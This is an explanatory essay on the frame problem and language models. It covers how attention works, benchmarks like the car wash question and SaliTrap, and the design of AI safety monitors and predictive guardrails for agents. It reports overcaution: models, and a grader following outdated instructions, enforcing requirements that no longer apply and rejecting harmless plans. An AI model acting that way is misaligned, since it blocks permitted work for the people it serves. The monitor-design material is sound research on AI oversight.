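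A language model can't predict text well without some sensitivity to which earlier parts bear on what comes next. Suppose a report begins "We deleted the old checkpoints on Monday, and on Thursday the legal department". The deletion helps the model predict the rest of the sentence, but the day's weather doesn't, even if the report mentioned it. Over trillions of tokens, training favours parameters that connect deletions with lawyers, backups and people who still needed the files, without anyone having to choose these connections in advance.

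The task a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a program trained to predict words can do nothing else. Developers also train language models further, on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of answers.

Fodor did not expect this kind of learning to get far. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, quotes his complaint in 2000 that no machine could translate everyday English into everyday Italian, summarise texts, or learn much except statistical generalisations. Networks now translate and summarise well by statistical generalisation, and Shea concludes that it is much more powerful than people had thought. On his account, every training example affects a network's parameters, so the parameters come to contain assumptions about what is relevant. The network therefore doesn't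 have to search past examples for the relevant ones when it receives a new input.

This also suggests an answer to Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Shea imagines someone shouting "fire!" in a theatre. The right response depends on whether the shout comes from the house manager or from an actor in the play, and it would be different on a cold camping trip. A network doesn't need a separate step to identify the context, because the context is part of its input and training has shaped its response to the word and the surroundings together. If the input includes enough of the surroundings, the regress doesn't start.

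### How attention works

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. Attention computes weights that, according to Millière and Buckner, "reflect contextual relevance". In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention lets the model connect "it" with "class".

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three tables of parameters to get three new vectors. One can think of the query as a description of the information that would be useful at this token, the key as a description of what the token has to offer, and the value as the information it passes on. The model then updates a token in four steps:

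1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each token up to and including itself, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each of those tokens.
2. It divides the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a query. Scores tend to be larger when *d* is larger, and very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token.
3. It applies a function called softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1.
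4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables containing the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula covers everything except the restriction to earlier tokens:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Suppose a text consists of three tokens, "logs", "checkpoints" and "legal hold", in that order. The numbers in this example are invented. With *d* = 4, the query of "legal hold" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

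| Token | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logs | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (10, 0) |
| checkpoints | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (0, 10) |
| legal hold | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (1.35, 8.65), which is close to the value of "checkpoints". The model adds this sum to its vector for "legal hold", which now represents something more like "legal hold on checkpoints".

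If "compressed" replaces "legal hold", and the new token has the query (0, 2, 0, 0) and a score of 0 with its own key, the scores become 2, 1 and 0. "Logs" then gets a weight of 0.67 and "checkpoints" gets 0.24. So using "legal hold" instead of "compressed" raises the weight on "checkpoints" from 0.24 to 0.84. In a real model, the link between "legal hold" and "checkpoints" would come from the parameters that produce the queries and keys, not from a rule that a programmer wrote.

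### Any fact in the context, at a fixed price

A transformer has many attention heads, arranged in layers, and each head does this computation with its own parameters. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in every head a token can draw on any earlier token in the context (the text the model is working with), whatever the subject. This is close to what Fodor meant by isotropy, at least for facts in the context.

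The amount of computation depends on the length of the text, not on how obscure the connections are. A text of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs, including each token paired with itself, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens. If each query has 128 entries, one head needs 6.4 billion multiplications to score all the pairs. A current AI chip can do that in less than a thousandth of a second.

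The legal hold depends on three facts together, but the model's layers let it avoid testing every group of three. Suppose the context contains the lawyer's email, then the planning note, then the plan. In one layer, the representation of "Alder" in the note can take in information about the hold from the email and about the April runs from its own sentence. In the next layer, the representation of "run_0417" in the plan can take in both from "Alder". Two rounds of pairwise comparison are enough, as in Shanahan and Baars's global workspace, but here no designer had to build a specialist for legal notices.

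Researchers who study how networks work internally have found mechanisms of roughly this kind. *Beyond Pattern Matching* mentions attention heads that copy sequences, circuits that track an entity across long contexts, and structures that do something like reasoning by analogy, which was Fodor's extreme case.

Fodor thought that going through everything would take too long. A transformer does go through its whole context, and this is quick for 10,000 tokens.

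### What attention leaves open

The amount of computation attention needs is fixed only for a given length of text, and it grows with the square of that length. A company's archive of 10 million emails, with 200 tokens each, has 2 billion tokens and therefore about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs per head, 40 billion times as many as for 10,000 tokens. In practice, something has to choose which emails the model reads, and attention can't give the lawyer's email any weight if it isn't among them.

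Language models also learn many facts in training, such as that courts can require companies to keep records. This knowledge affects a monitor's verdict only if something in the context evokes it. A plan that reads like routine housekeeping may evoke what the model has learned about disk space but nothing about lawsuits, even though the model could explain legal holds if asked. How often models overlook unstated requirements is an empirical question.

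Attention weights measure how strongly one token draws on another, but a high weight does not show that a fact is relevant to the plan. The weights in a head always add up to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when nothing in the context matters. A head that tracks grammar may give a large weight to the subject of a sentence only because the verb has to agree with it. Attention weights are therefore a kind of learned salience, which matches relevance only as well as training has made it.

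A fact can also have a high weight in one layer without influencing the verdict, because later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner explain that finding information in a model's internal activity shows only that it is present. To establish that the model uses it, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In one such experiment, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers could test a monitor the same way, by erasing the information about the hold and checking whether the monitor then accepts the plan.

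Even when a monitor's correct verdict depends on the right words, it may be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a monitor has learned that texts containing the word "legal" often describe trouble. It will reject the deletion of run_0417 after reading the lawyer's email, but it may also reject the deletion of a spare copy of a file called legal_notice_template. If the lawyer writes "please keep everything on Alder" without using the word "legal", the monitor may accept the deletion of run_0417.

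### Whether networks escape the frame problem

Language models do not clearly refute Fodor, because his argument was about programs that apply rules to sentence-like symbols, and a transformer is not obviously a program of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the frame problem gets much of its philosophical significance from the assumption that such programs explain thought. A follower of Fodor could even count the success of networks in his favour, since he had argued that a different kind of process must be at work. The models do refute his low opinion of statistical learning. They also support Ludwig and Schneider's reply to him, because each multiplication in a transformer depends only on the two numbers involved, yet the effect of a word on the output depends on the whole context.

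Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, concluded that the frame problem was as serious for networks as for classical programs. They doubted that distributed representations, in which many units of a network jointly represent each item, could encode large amounts of complexly structured information. They also doubted that the models of the time would scale up to a realistic size.

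Later evidence counts against their doubt about scale. Millière and Buckner report extensive evidence that modern models are sensitive to the structure of sentences. For instance, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it predicts "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb are next to each other can still make the verb agree with its subject when many words separate the two.

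Samuels's point that any account of thinking has to explain relevance applies to networks of any size. A psychologist who builds a network that picks out what matters still has to explain how it does so. This matters less to someone who only needs a monitor, although it is hard to predict when a monitor will fail if nobody understands why it succeeds.

Shea takes a position between the two sides. He argues that networks avoid the frame problem instead of solving it, and that they face another problem, which he takes from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and calls the if-then problem. For example, you might notice one evening that a tree has come into fruit, and the next morning have to decide which way to turn when you leave home. A network can respond correctly if it treats everything between the two moments as one long input. But it then needs a suitable response to every possible history,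 and the number of possible histories grows without limit. Longer inputs also take much more computing power.

The remedy is to store the observation as a separate memory and look it up in the morning, but this again raises the question of which memories to look up. Shea describes a simulated world in which each character has a record of everything it has experienced. A program selects memories based on how recent, important and relevant they are, and gives them to a language model. To assess relevance, the program compares the current situation with every memory in the record. Such an exhaustive search is feasible for a simulated village, but Shea doesn't regard it as a solution.

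His own proposal is that searching by similarity partly explains how people manage. A network can represent things as points in a space, with similar things close together, and measure closeness in different respects. Tigers and dolphins are close in size but far apart in how dangerous they are. A thinker can recall useful facts by moving to nearby points, first in one respect and then in another, without going through a list.

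Machery (2026), reviewing *Concepts at the Interface*, objects that similarity is not the same as relevance. Comparing things in a different respect helps only if that respect is relevant, and choosing a relevant one may be the frame problem again. On the server, the messages most similar to a request for disk space will be other messages about disk space. A search that compared messages by legal status might find the lawyer's email, but something would first have to select legal status.

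Training can build in this selection, which Machery rightly calls a judgement of relevance, just as a designer can build in a heuristic. A model that has learned from many accounts of deletions that ended in court may look for legal holds whenever a plan deletes company records. The remaining question is how often the learned choice is right. Machery also points out a tension that training cannot remove. The more kinds of information a concept leads to, the more isotropic the search is, but the less the concept narrows it. A monitor that follows every association of "run_0417" will again read irrelevant material such as the lunch menu from Alder Street.

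Some AI researchers think the difficulty comes from change. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) calls the modern version the "prediction frame problem". A language system should be able to handle any symbol as it appears in use, but the paper argues that current models are limited to their training data and cannot keep learning as language changes. In the earlier example, a monitor trained before the company bought a hospital in March has learned nothing about that company's patients. It knows a good deal about patients' records in general, so a single sentence in its context announcing the purchase might be enough. The objection is stronger when nobody thinks to add that sentence.

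Another argument concerns what text leaves out. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, an online discussion of his book, Shea takes up the philosopher Sarah Fisher's point that language models lack many of the specialised systems people use to simulate situations. They don't seem to have a mental map of space, for example. This matters less when a plan involves files than when it involves moving furniture, and a developer can let a monitor consult a simulator or a job scheduler. Jaeger and colleagues, who think that only organisms can turn a vague predicament into a definite problem, could add that the people who wrote the training text had already done this before the model learned from it. That would explain why a model can be good at recognising familiar kinds of trouble, and it would be a reason for caution about unfamiliar ones.

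Many doubts about whether language models have common sense date from when models were much weaker. An episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* opened by calling the lack of common sense a telltale sign that the intelligence of language models is artificial. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) treated the question as open in *Can AI have common sense?* Newer models need new tests, and it is not easy to design one that captures the frame problem.

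### A test with ten facts

Shoko Oka, an independent researcher, tried to do so in June 2025. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, a model plays a guide in a city, and the prompt lists ten facts:

- There is an old café on the street.
- A car has broken down and stands on the street.
- Children are playing in the square.
- The windows of a distant building have started flashing.
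- It is sunny, but light rain is likely in the afternoon.
- A shopping mall is giving away ice cream.
- An apartment building could collapse at any moment.
- Ambulances are coming and going at a large hospital.
- Vehicle inspections are delaying trains at the station.
- Mimosa is in full bloom in a park.

In the prompt, a visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to decide which facts affect the choice of route and then suggest one. The prompt then adds that there is construction work on the way, that a path near the café is closed, and that the visitor wants to take a train from the station to a museum after the library. The model has to revise the route.

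Oka gave this prompt five times to each of twelve models, one of them in two versions, for thirteen conditions in total. Each answer could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, for a maximum of 60: selecting relevant information, building and updating a picture of the situation, logical consistency, adaptability, quality of the route, and clarity.

| Model | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
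| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28–28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 | 19–19 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 | 10–10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
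| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0–0 |

The four commercial models did far better than the small open ones. On selecting relevant information, the criterion closest to the frame problem, ChatGPT o3 averaged 9.2 out of 10 and ChatGPT 4o averaged 8.2. Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to have a substantial ability to answer the problem.

All the scores came from a single rater, ChatGPT 4o, which was also one of the models tested and finished second. Oka hid the models' names from it and acknowledges that its scores still need to be compared with human ratings. Oka describes the answers of Phi 3 and its compressed version as identical on the surface, yet the rater gave one 28 points and the other 19. The large gap between the best and worst models is probably real, since several of the small models often produced no usable answer, but a difference of three or four points may mean little.

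In its comments on ChatGPT 4o, the rater noted that the model's five answers disagreed about whether to ignore the flashing windows. It counted this as a weakness, but the prompt doesn't give enough information to decide. The flashing could come from a party or a fire, and a guide would need to find out which before deciding whether it affected the route. The apartment building's relevance is also unclear, because the prompt doesn't give its location.

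Even a perfect score from a perfect rater would not show that a model can solve the open-ended problem, because the model is given all ten facts, asked which of them matter, and told of each change as it happens. With only ten facts, it can consider every one in turn, as Dennett's R2D1 tried to do. The monitor on the server has no such list, and nobody tells it that the answer is in a mailbox. Oka's guide would face the same difficulty if it had to work out what to ask before setting off, since the ten facts don't include whether the library is open.

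## Do language models apply the considerations they know?

Without a list like Oka's, a monitor has to supply the decisive consideration from what it learned in training. In February 2026, a question that tests this ability spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most chatbots recommended walking.

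In *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, the Taiwanese journalist 柯 (2026) described an early comparison of chatbot answers to whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT recommended walking. Gemini recommended driving, and its reply included a question about whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

The AI company Opper then put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose driving on a first run. In a second test, which ran each model ten times, only 5 chose driving every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5 percent chose driving.

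Models sometimes gave the correct answer for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but recommended walking each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash but still recommended walking. If replies are scored only on the final recommendation, Sonar's first reply counts as correct and Claude's scores no better than one that never mentioned the car.

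### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the need for the car influences a model's answer. They used seven models with public weights, which let them compute the exact probability of each answer. Their score is

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They computed it for fourteen distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, first for a trip to a car wash and then for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

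In all seven models, *s* for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as *s* for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. If a model had treated the car's presence as a requirement, *s* for the car wash would have been below zero at every distance, and distance would hardly have affected it.

For example, at 10 metres Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Needing the car at the car wash reduced the model's preference for walking, as a heavy bag might, but didn't rule walking out.

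GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven that favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away, but its score also fell with distance. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it favoured walking only slightly (*s* = 0.9), so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. Anyone who had asked it only about the car wash would have concluded that it applied the requirement.

Li and colleagues measured these probabilities immediately after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning. The curves therefore show the initial answers of fairly small models. A larger model might correct its initial answer by reasoning for longer.

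To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave them to fourteen models. Most of the prompts combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. Where the requirement applied, the models gave the right answer 84.2 percent of the time on average, but this varied with the kind of requirement:

| Unstated requirement | Average accuracy |
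| --- | --- |
| An object has to be present (the car at the car wash) | 61.5% |
| A step or a time window matters (the shop is closed) | 81.7% |
| The service has to be on offer (tyre repair at a petrol station) | 83.9% |
| The means have to be able to do the job (carrying a sofa on foot) | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold (no driving on a flat tyre) | 93.3% |

In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 84.3 percent as the cue became weaker.

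The colleague's job on the server also fails because an object is in the wrong place. The prompts were about everyday errands, so they don't show whether models have the same weakness with files. A designer could find out by testing a monitor on plans that move files other programs need.

### When the requirement goes away

A model could get all of these answers right just by preferring the cautious option. A model that always recommends driving will be right about the car wash, but wrong when the errand is to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action in each.

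In the Active version the requirement applies, and in the Removed version it doesn't. Let *p*(Active) be how often a model chooses the action the requirement calls for when it applies, and *p*(Removed) how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*(Active) − *p*(Removed)

A perfect model has *S* = 1. A model that always recommends driving has *S* = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that always recommends walking.

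Claude Opus 4.6 answered every Active question correctly, but also chose the cautious action in 18 percent of the Removed ones, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. DeepSeek R1's selectivity is 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models and DeepSeek R1 fifth by accuracy on the Active questions alone, but DeepSeek R1 ranked second and Claude Opus 4.6 fourth by selectivity.

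| | *p*(Active) | *p*(Removed) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
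| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and by less than the margin of error. The human score is inflated, though, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs and dropped questions on which people disagreed. The gap between people and models may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

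If we think of the cautious action as rejecting a plan, *p*(Removed) is a monitor's false alarm rate and 1 − *p*(Active) is its miss rate. Selectivity weights the two rates equally, which is rarely right for a monitor. In the earlier example, 10 plans in 10,000 deserve rejection, each miss loses 200 hours and each false alarm loses one. A monitor with Claude Opus 4.6's rates would miss nothing but lose about 1,800 hours to false alarms. One with DeepSeek R1's rates would lose about 80 hours to misses and 1,200 to false alarms. One with Llama 4 Scout's rates would lose about 4,300 hours in total, more than twice the 2,000 lost by accepting every plan.

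The rates for real plans would differ from those for questions about couches. But when harmful plans are this rare, a monitor that over-applies a requirement can be worse than no monitor, even if each miss is two hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

The models still often made mistakes where an object has to be present. On those pairs, they answered 73 percent of Active questions correctly, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 answered 47 percent correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes.

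Li and colleagues also added a clause to the Active questions. In the couch example, the clause either stated that the couch was far too heavy to carry or described its light grey cover. The irrelevant clause changed no model's accuracy by more than about two percentage points. The relevant clause helped the models that had often missed the requirement, and Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher with it than with the irrelevant clause. The models evidently have some ability to tell which added facts matter.

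### A grader that knew the requirement

Stating a requirement helps, but another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that giving a monitor a written list of requirements to enforce can fail badly.

Researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers twice, with different instructions. In one round, the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the answer to be graded, and GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly. In the other round, the instructions described the requirement the scenario was about, such as needing a vehicle to use a drive-through, and named the tempting wrong answer. They used the same description for every version of a scenario, including the one without the requirement.

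With the second set of instructions, GPT-5.4 still graded all 360 answers correctly when the requirement applied. When it no longer applied, 96 of the 120 answers were correct, but GPT-5.4 marked 95 of those wrong.

The instructions were partly to blame, because the answer they described as the mistake had become correct. A person who trusted them might have made the same error. But the question contained the fact that made the description out of date, and GPT-5.4 almost always followed the instructions anyway.

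The monitor on the server could make the same mistake. Suppose its instructions explain that Alder's files are under a legal hold and that agents often delete them to save space. In June the lawsuit ends, and the lawyer sends an email lifting the hold. The monitor may keep rejecting deletions even with that email in its context. If it made this mistake as often as the grader did, it would stop about 990 of every 1,000 harmless deletions.

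A designer can reduce the risk by writing the condition into the rule, so that the monitor rejects a deletion only if the register lists the project as on hold today. A separate step that looks up the hold before the monitor reads the rule would be safer still. The designer should also test each rule on pairs of plans, one from before the lawyer lifts the hold and one from after.

Developers who use a model to grade a monitor face the same problem. A grader with out-of-date instructions would count correct acceptances as misses, and training on its grades would teach the monitor to reject harmless plans more often.

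### Pointing out a problem and going ahead

The errands in these experiments are short. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested twelve models on longer requests that are impossible for some ordinary reason but include figures that make them look like arithmetic problems. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 of these requests. One asks how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, given the load per trip, the worker's pace and the price. Another asks how much change a shopper will get after paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens. A response avoids the trap only if it points out the impossibility and declines to do the calculation.

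Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8 percent of the traps. Eight of the twelve models avoided fewer than 30 percent, and MiniMax-M2.7 avoided only 8.8 percent. Wu and colleagues selected the requests to provoke failure, so these results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. They tested candidate requests on a group of strong models, rewrote the ones that were too easy, and kept the ones that caused mistakes.

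Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to "salience bias", meaning that figures in a request lead a model to start calculating before it checks whether the task is possible. Models avoided fewer traps when requests contained more figures, but those requests may also have differed in other ways, so the figures may not be the whole cause.

Many responses pointed out the impossibility and did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0 percent of the requests and avoided the trap on 27.1 percent. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognising the trap, but their figure excludes the requests where it recognised the trap and declined. Including those lowers the share to about 56 percent.

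A warning followed by a calculation might still help someone planning to move sand. But a monitor that writes "this folder may be under legal hold" and then accepts the plan to delete it has failed, because only the monitor's verdict can stop the deletion.

Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models, using different prompts, on cases where the models had pointed out the problem and gone ahead anyway. When asked only whether the impossible thing was possible, without the task around it, the models answered correctly 90 to 97 percent of the time. When the task was kept and a mild hint came before it, the success rate ranged from 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99 percent for GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it.

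This conclusion was almost guaranteed for the cases they chose, since the responses had already mentioned the problem. They did not repeat the experiment where a response had never mentioned the problem, which happened on 31 percent of requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 percent for DeepSeek R1. The models probably have the knowledge in those cases too, since it is common knowledge that a funnel has a hole in the bottom.

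In *Common Sense vs. Morality*, Purkayastha, Kushare and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this from small models. They hid contradictions, such as moonlight on the night of a new moon, in stories about moral dilemmas. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the contradiction in 26 percent of its replies when it only had to answer the question at the end of the story, and in 85 percent when it was also instructed to point out contradictions.

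### Whether prompting helps

If a model already has the relevant knowledge, the right instruction might get the model to use it. Wu and colleagues tried three instructions on two models, and each raised both models' avoidance rates by about 18 percentage points or more. The most effective instruction was to check first whether the tools and conditions allow the task at all. It raised GLM-5.1's rate from 25.9 to 57.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 percent.

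Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from telling four models to think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when a requirement applied, but the rate at which it applied absent requirements rose by five points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, almost entirely by making it apply requirements that weren't there.

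The two papers may both be right. Every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that becomes suspicious of everything scores higher, and the benchmark cannot measure how this harms its responses to ordinary requests. Li and colleagues' pairs can measure that harm, but three of their four models already chose correctly in more than 90 percent of the Active questions, so an instruction had little room to improve their scores. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each request in SaliTrap a harmless twin, such as one with a bucket instead of a funnel. If the instruction that helps models avoid the funnel trap also makes them refuse the bucket request, much of the gain comes from suspicion of all requests.

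The order in which a model writes its answer may matter too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times under each of several conditions. Without instructions, the model never answered correctly. Telling it about the car and where it was parked raised its accuracy to 30 percent, but telling it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result raised it to 85 percent. Having to state the goal apparently helped the model more than extra facts did.

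The instruction helped much less in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instruction to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the instruction in two versions of a commercial interview coach's prompt of more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with the other. The longer prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". In one reply, the model recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

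Jo concludes that the model committed to an answer before reasoning. That is plausible, although the prompts differed in many ways and the experiment used only one question. A monitor's prompt will probably be long too, and the monitor's designer can easily require it to give reasons before its verdict.

### Consistency and newer models

A monitor may review a plan only once, so it matters whether the monitor would reach the same verdict on a second review. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 trick questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best. It answered correctly 80.3 percent of the time, but got only 74.0 percent of the questions right in all ten runs. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points for the two models tested both with and without it. It lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on naive physics by 27 points, though that category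 had only five questions.

Small changes in a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is always *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister, but an early version of GPT-4 was almost always right with some numbers and almost always wrong with others. That model is now old, but a monitor's designer could run a similar test by changing the folder names and file sizes in a plan and checking whether the monitor's verdict changes.

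*On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 39,000-item benchmark that tests whether a model's memory of common-sense facts matches its ability to understand and apply them. The benchmark was difficult for the models of the time.

More recent models do better on common-sense questions. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, lists Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, just below the 83.7 percent average for nine people. Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard in September 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent. Nine people are a small sample, and according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, they answered only some of the questions.

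A higher score on trick questions does not show that a model sets aside a requirement that no longer applies. Li and colleagues collected answers to the pairs in July 2026, and no test of this kind seems to have been published for models released since September.

Recent models also have trouble following written rules. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents have to follow a long company policy while they work, and the highest score is 52.3 percent, by Claude Opus 5.5. Completing a whole task under a policy is harder than judging one plan, so a monitor built on the same model might do considerably better.

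### How the four views read these results

People who favour formal checking can cite the distance curves as an argument for using logic. If a program's model of the world lists "the car is at the car wash" as a condition of washing the car, the program will reject a plan to walk whether the distance is 10 metres or 100 kilometres. The condition has no effect when the errand is to buy a gift card, so the program would have a selectivity of 1 on any pair its vocabulary covers. If a language model proposed the conditions and the program applied them, as in Ishay and Lee's work, the system would avoid the grader's mistake as long as its facts were up to date. The program would still depend on the language model for the conditions, but the better models identified most of them without help.

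The distance curves might remind Fodor's followers of his claim that a computation would have to give the thought of no wind the same weight in every plan. In the seven open models, the need for the car adds a roughly constant amount, when it should decide the answer by itself. The parallel is striking, but it falls well short of showing that relevance cannot be computed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none of the paired questions in which an object had to be present, and more than a quarter of the people in Opper's test also wrongly chose walking.

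"Walk if it's near" works well for most errands, so defenders of heuristics would expect it to fail on a question designed around an exception. They would be more interested in the tendency to apply requirements that aren't present, which looks like a rule to choose the safer option when in doubt. A designer would have to adjust that rule to how much harm each monitor's mistakes would do, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that general advice in the prompt does this poorly.

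The results give some support to the view that language models have learned what matters. Nobody told the models that couches are heavy or that a drive-through requires a vehicle, yet the five most selective models missed at most 4 percent of the requirements in the paired questions. They also ignored the colour of the couch. They more often erred by enforcing a requirement that no longer applied, and the grader made the same error almost every time. A monitor built on such a model might well take legal holds into account without a reminder, but its designer would still have to check that it allows the deletion once the hold has ended.

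## Can monitors foresee consequences that arrive later?

The car wash question tests whether a model notices a requirement that already applies, but some consequences of the server plan appear later. Moving the dataset at four in the afternoon harms nobody at the time, but the colleague's job fails at 2 a.m. A monitor that judges each action only by the present state of the disk would accept the move. Several research groups have therefore built monitors that predict an action's consequences and check them for harm. If the predictions were good enough, a designer might not have to decide where a monitor should look, because the harm would appear in the simulation.

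### How a predictive guardrail works

Researchers call such a monitor a predictive guardrail. Its main part is a world model, which predicts the state of the environment after an action. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a language model for this and apply it to agents that operate a desktop computer. Their guardrail works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes a candidate action.
2. The world model receives the action, the contents of the screen, the task, the agent's recent steps and a list of safety policies. It describes in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
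3. It compares these predictions with the policies and lists any that the action would violate.
4. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
5. If the score is higher, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted harm and revises its action and its plan. The loop then starts again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

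One example of delayed harm in SafePred is an agent that cleans up log files, which looks harmless until someone needs them for an audit. Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable, so SafePred has the world model summarize the long-term effect without simulating the steps that lead to it.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small neural network that never puts its predictions into words. The network summarises the agent's steps so far in a list of numbers of fixed length, updates the list for the proposed action, and computes one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up. The guardrail then passes, holds or blocks the action. To train it, Lin and colleagues labelled the hazardous steps in recorded tasks. An action that comes *k* steps before the first hazardous one, within a set limit, gets the training target

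exp(−(*k* − 1)/*ρ*),

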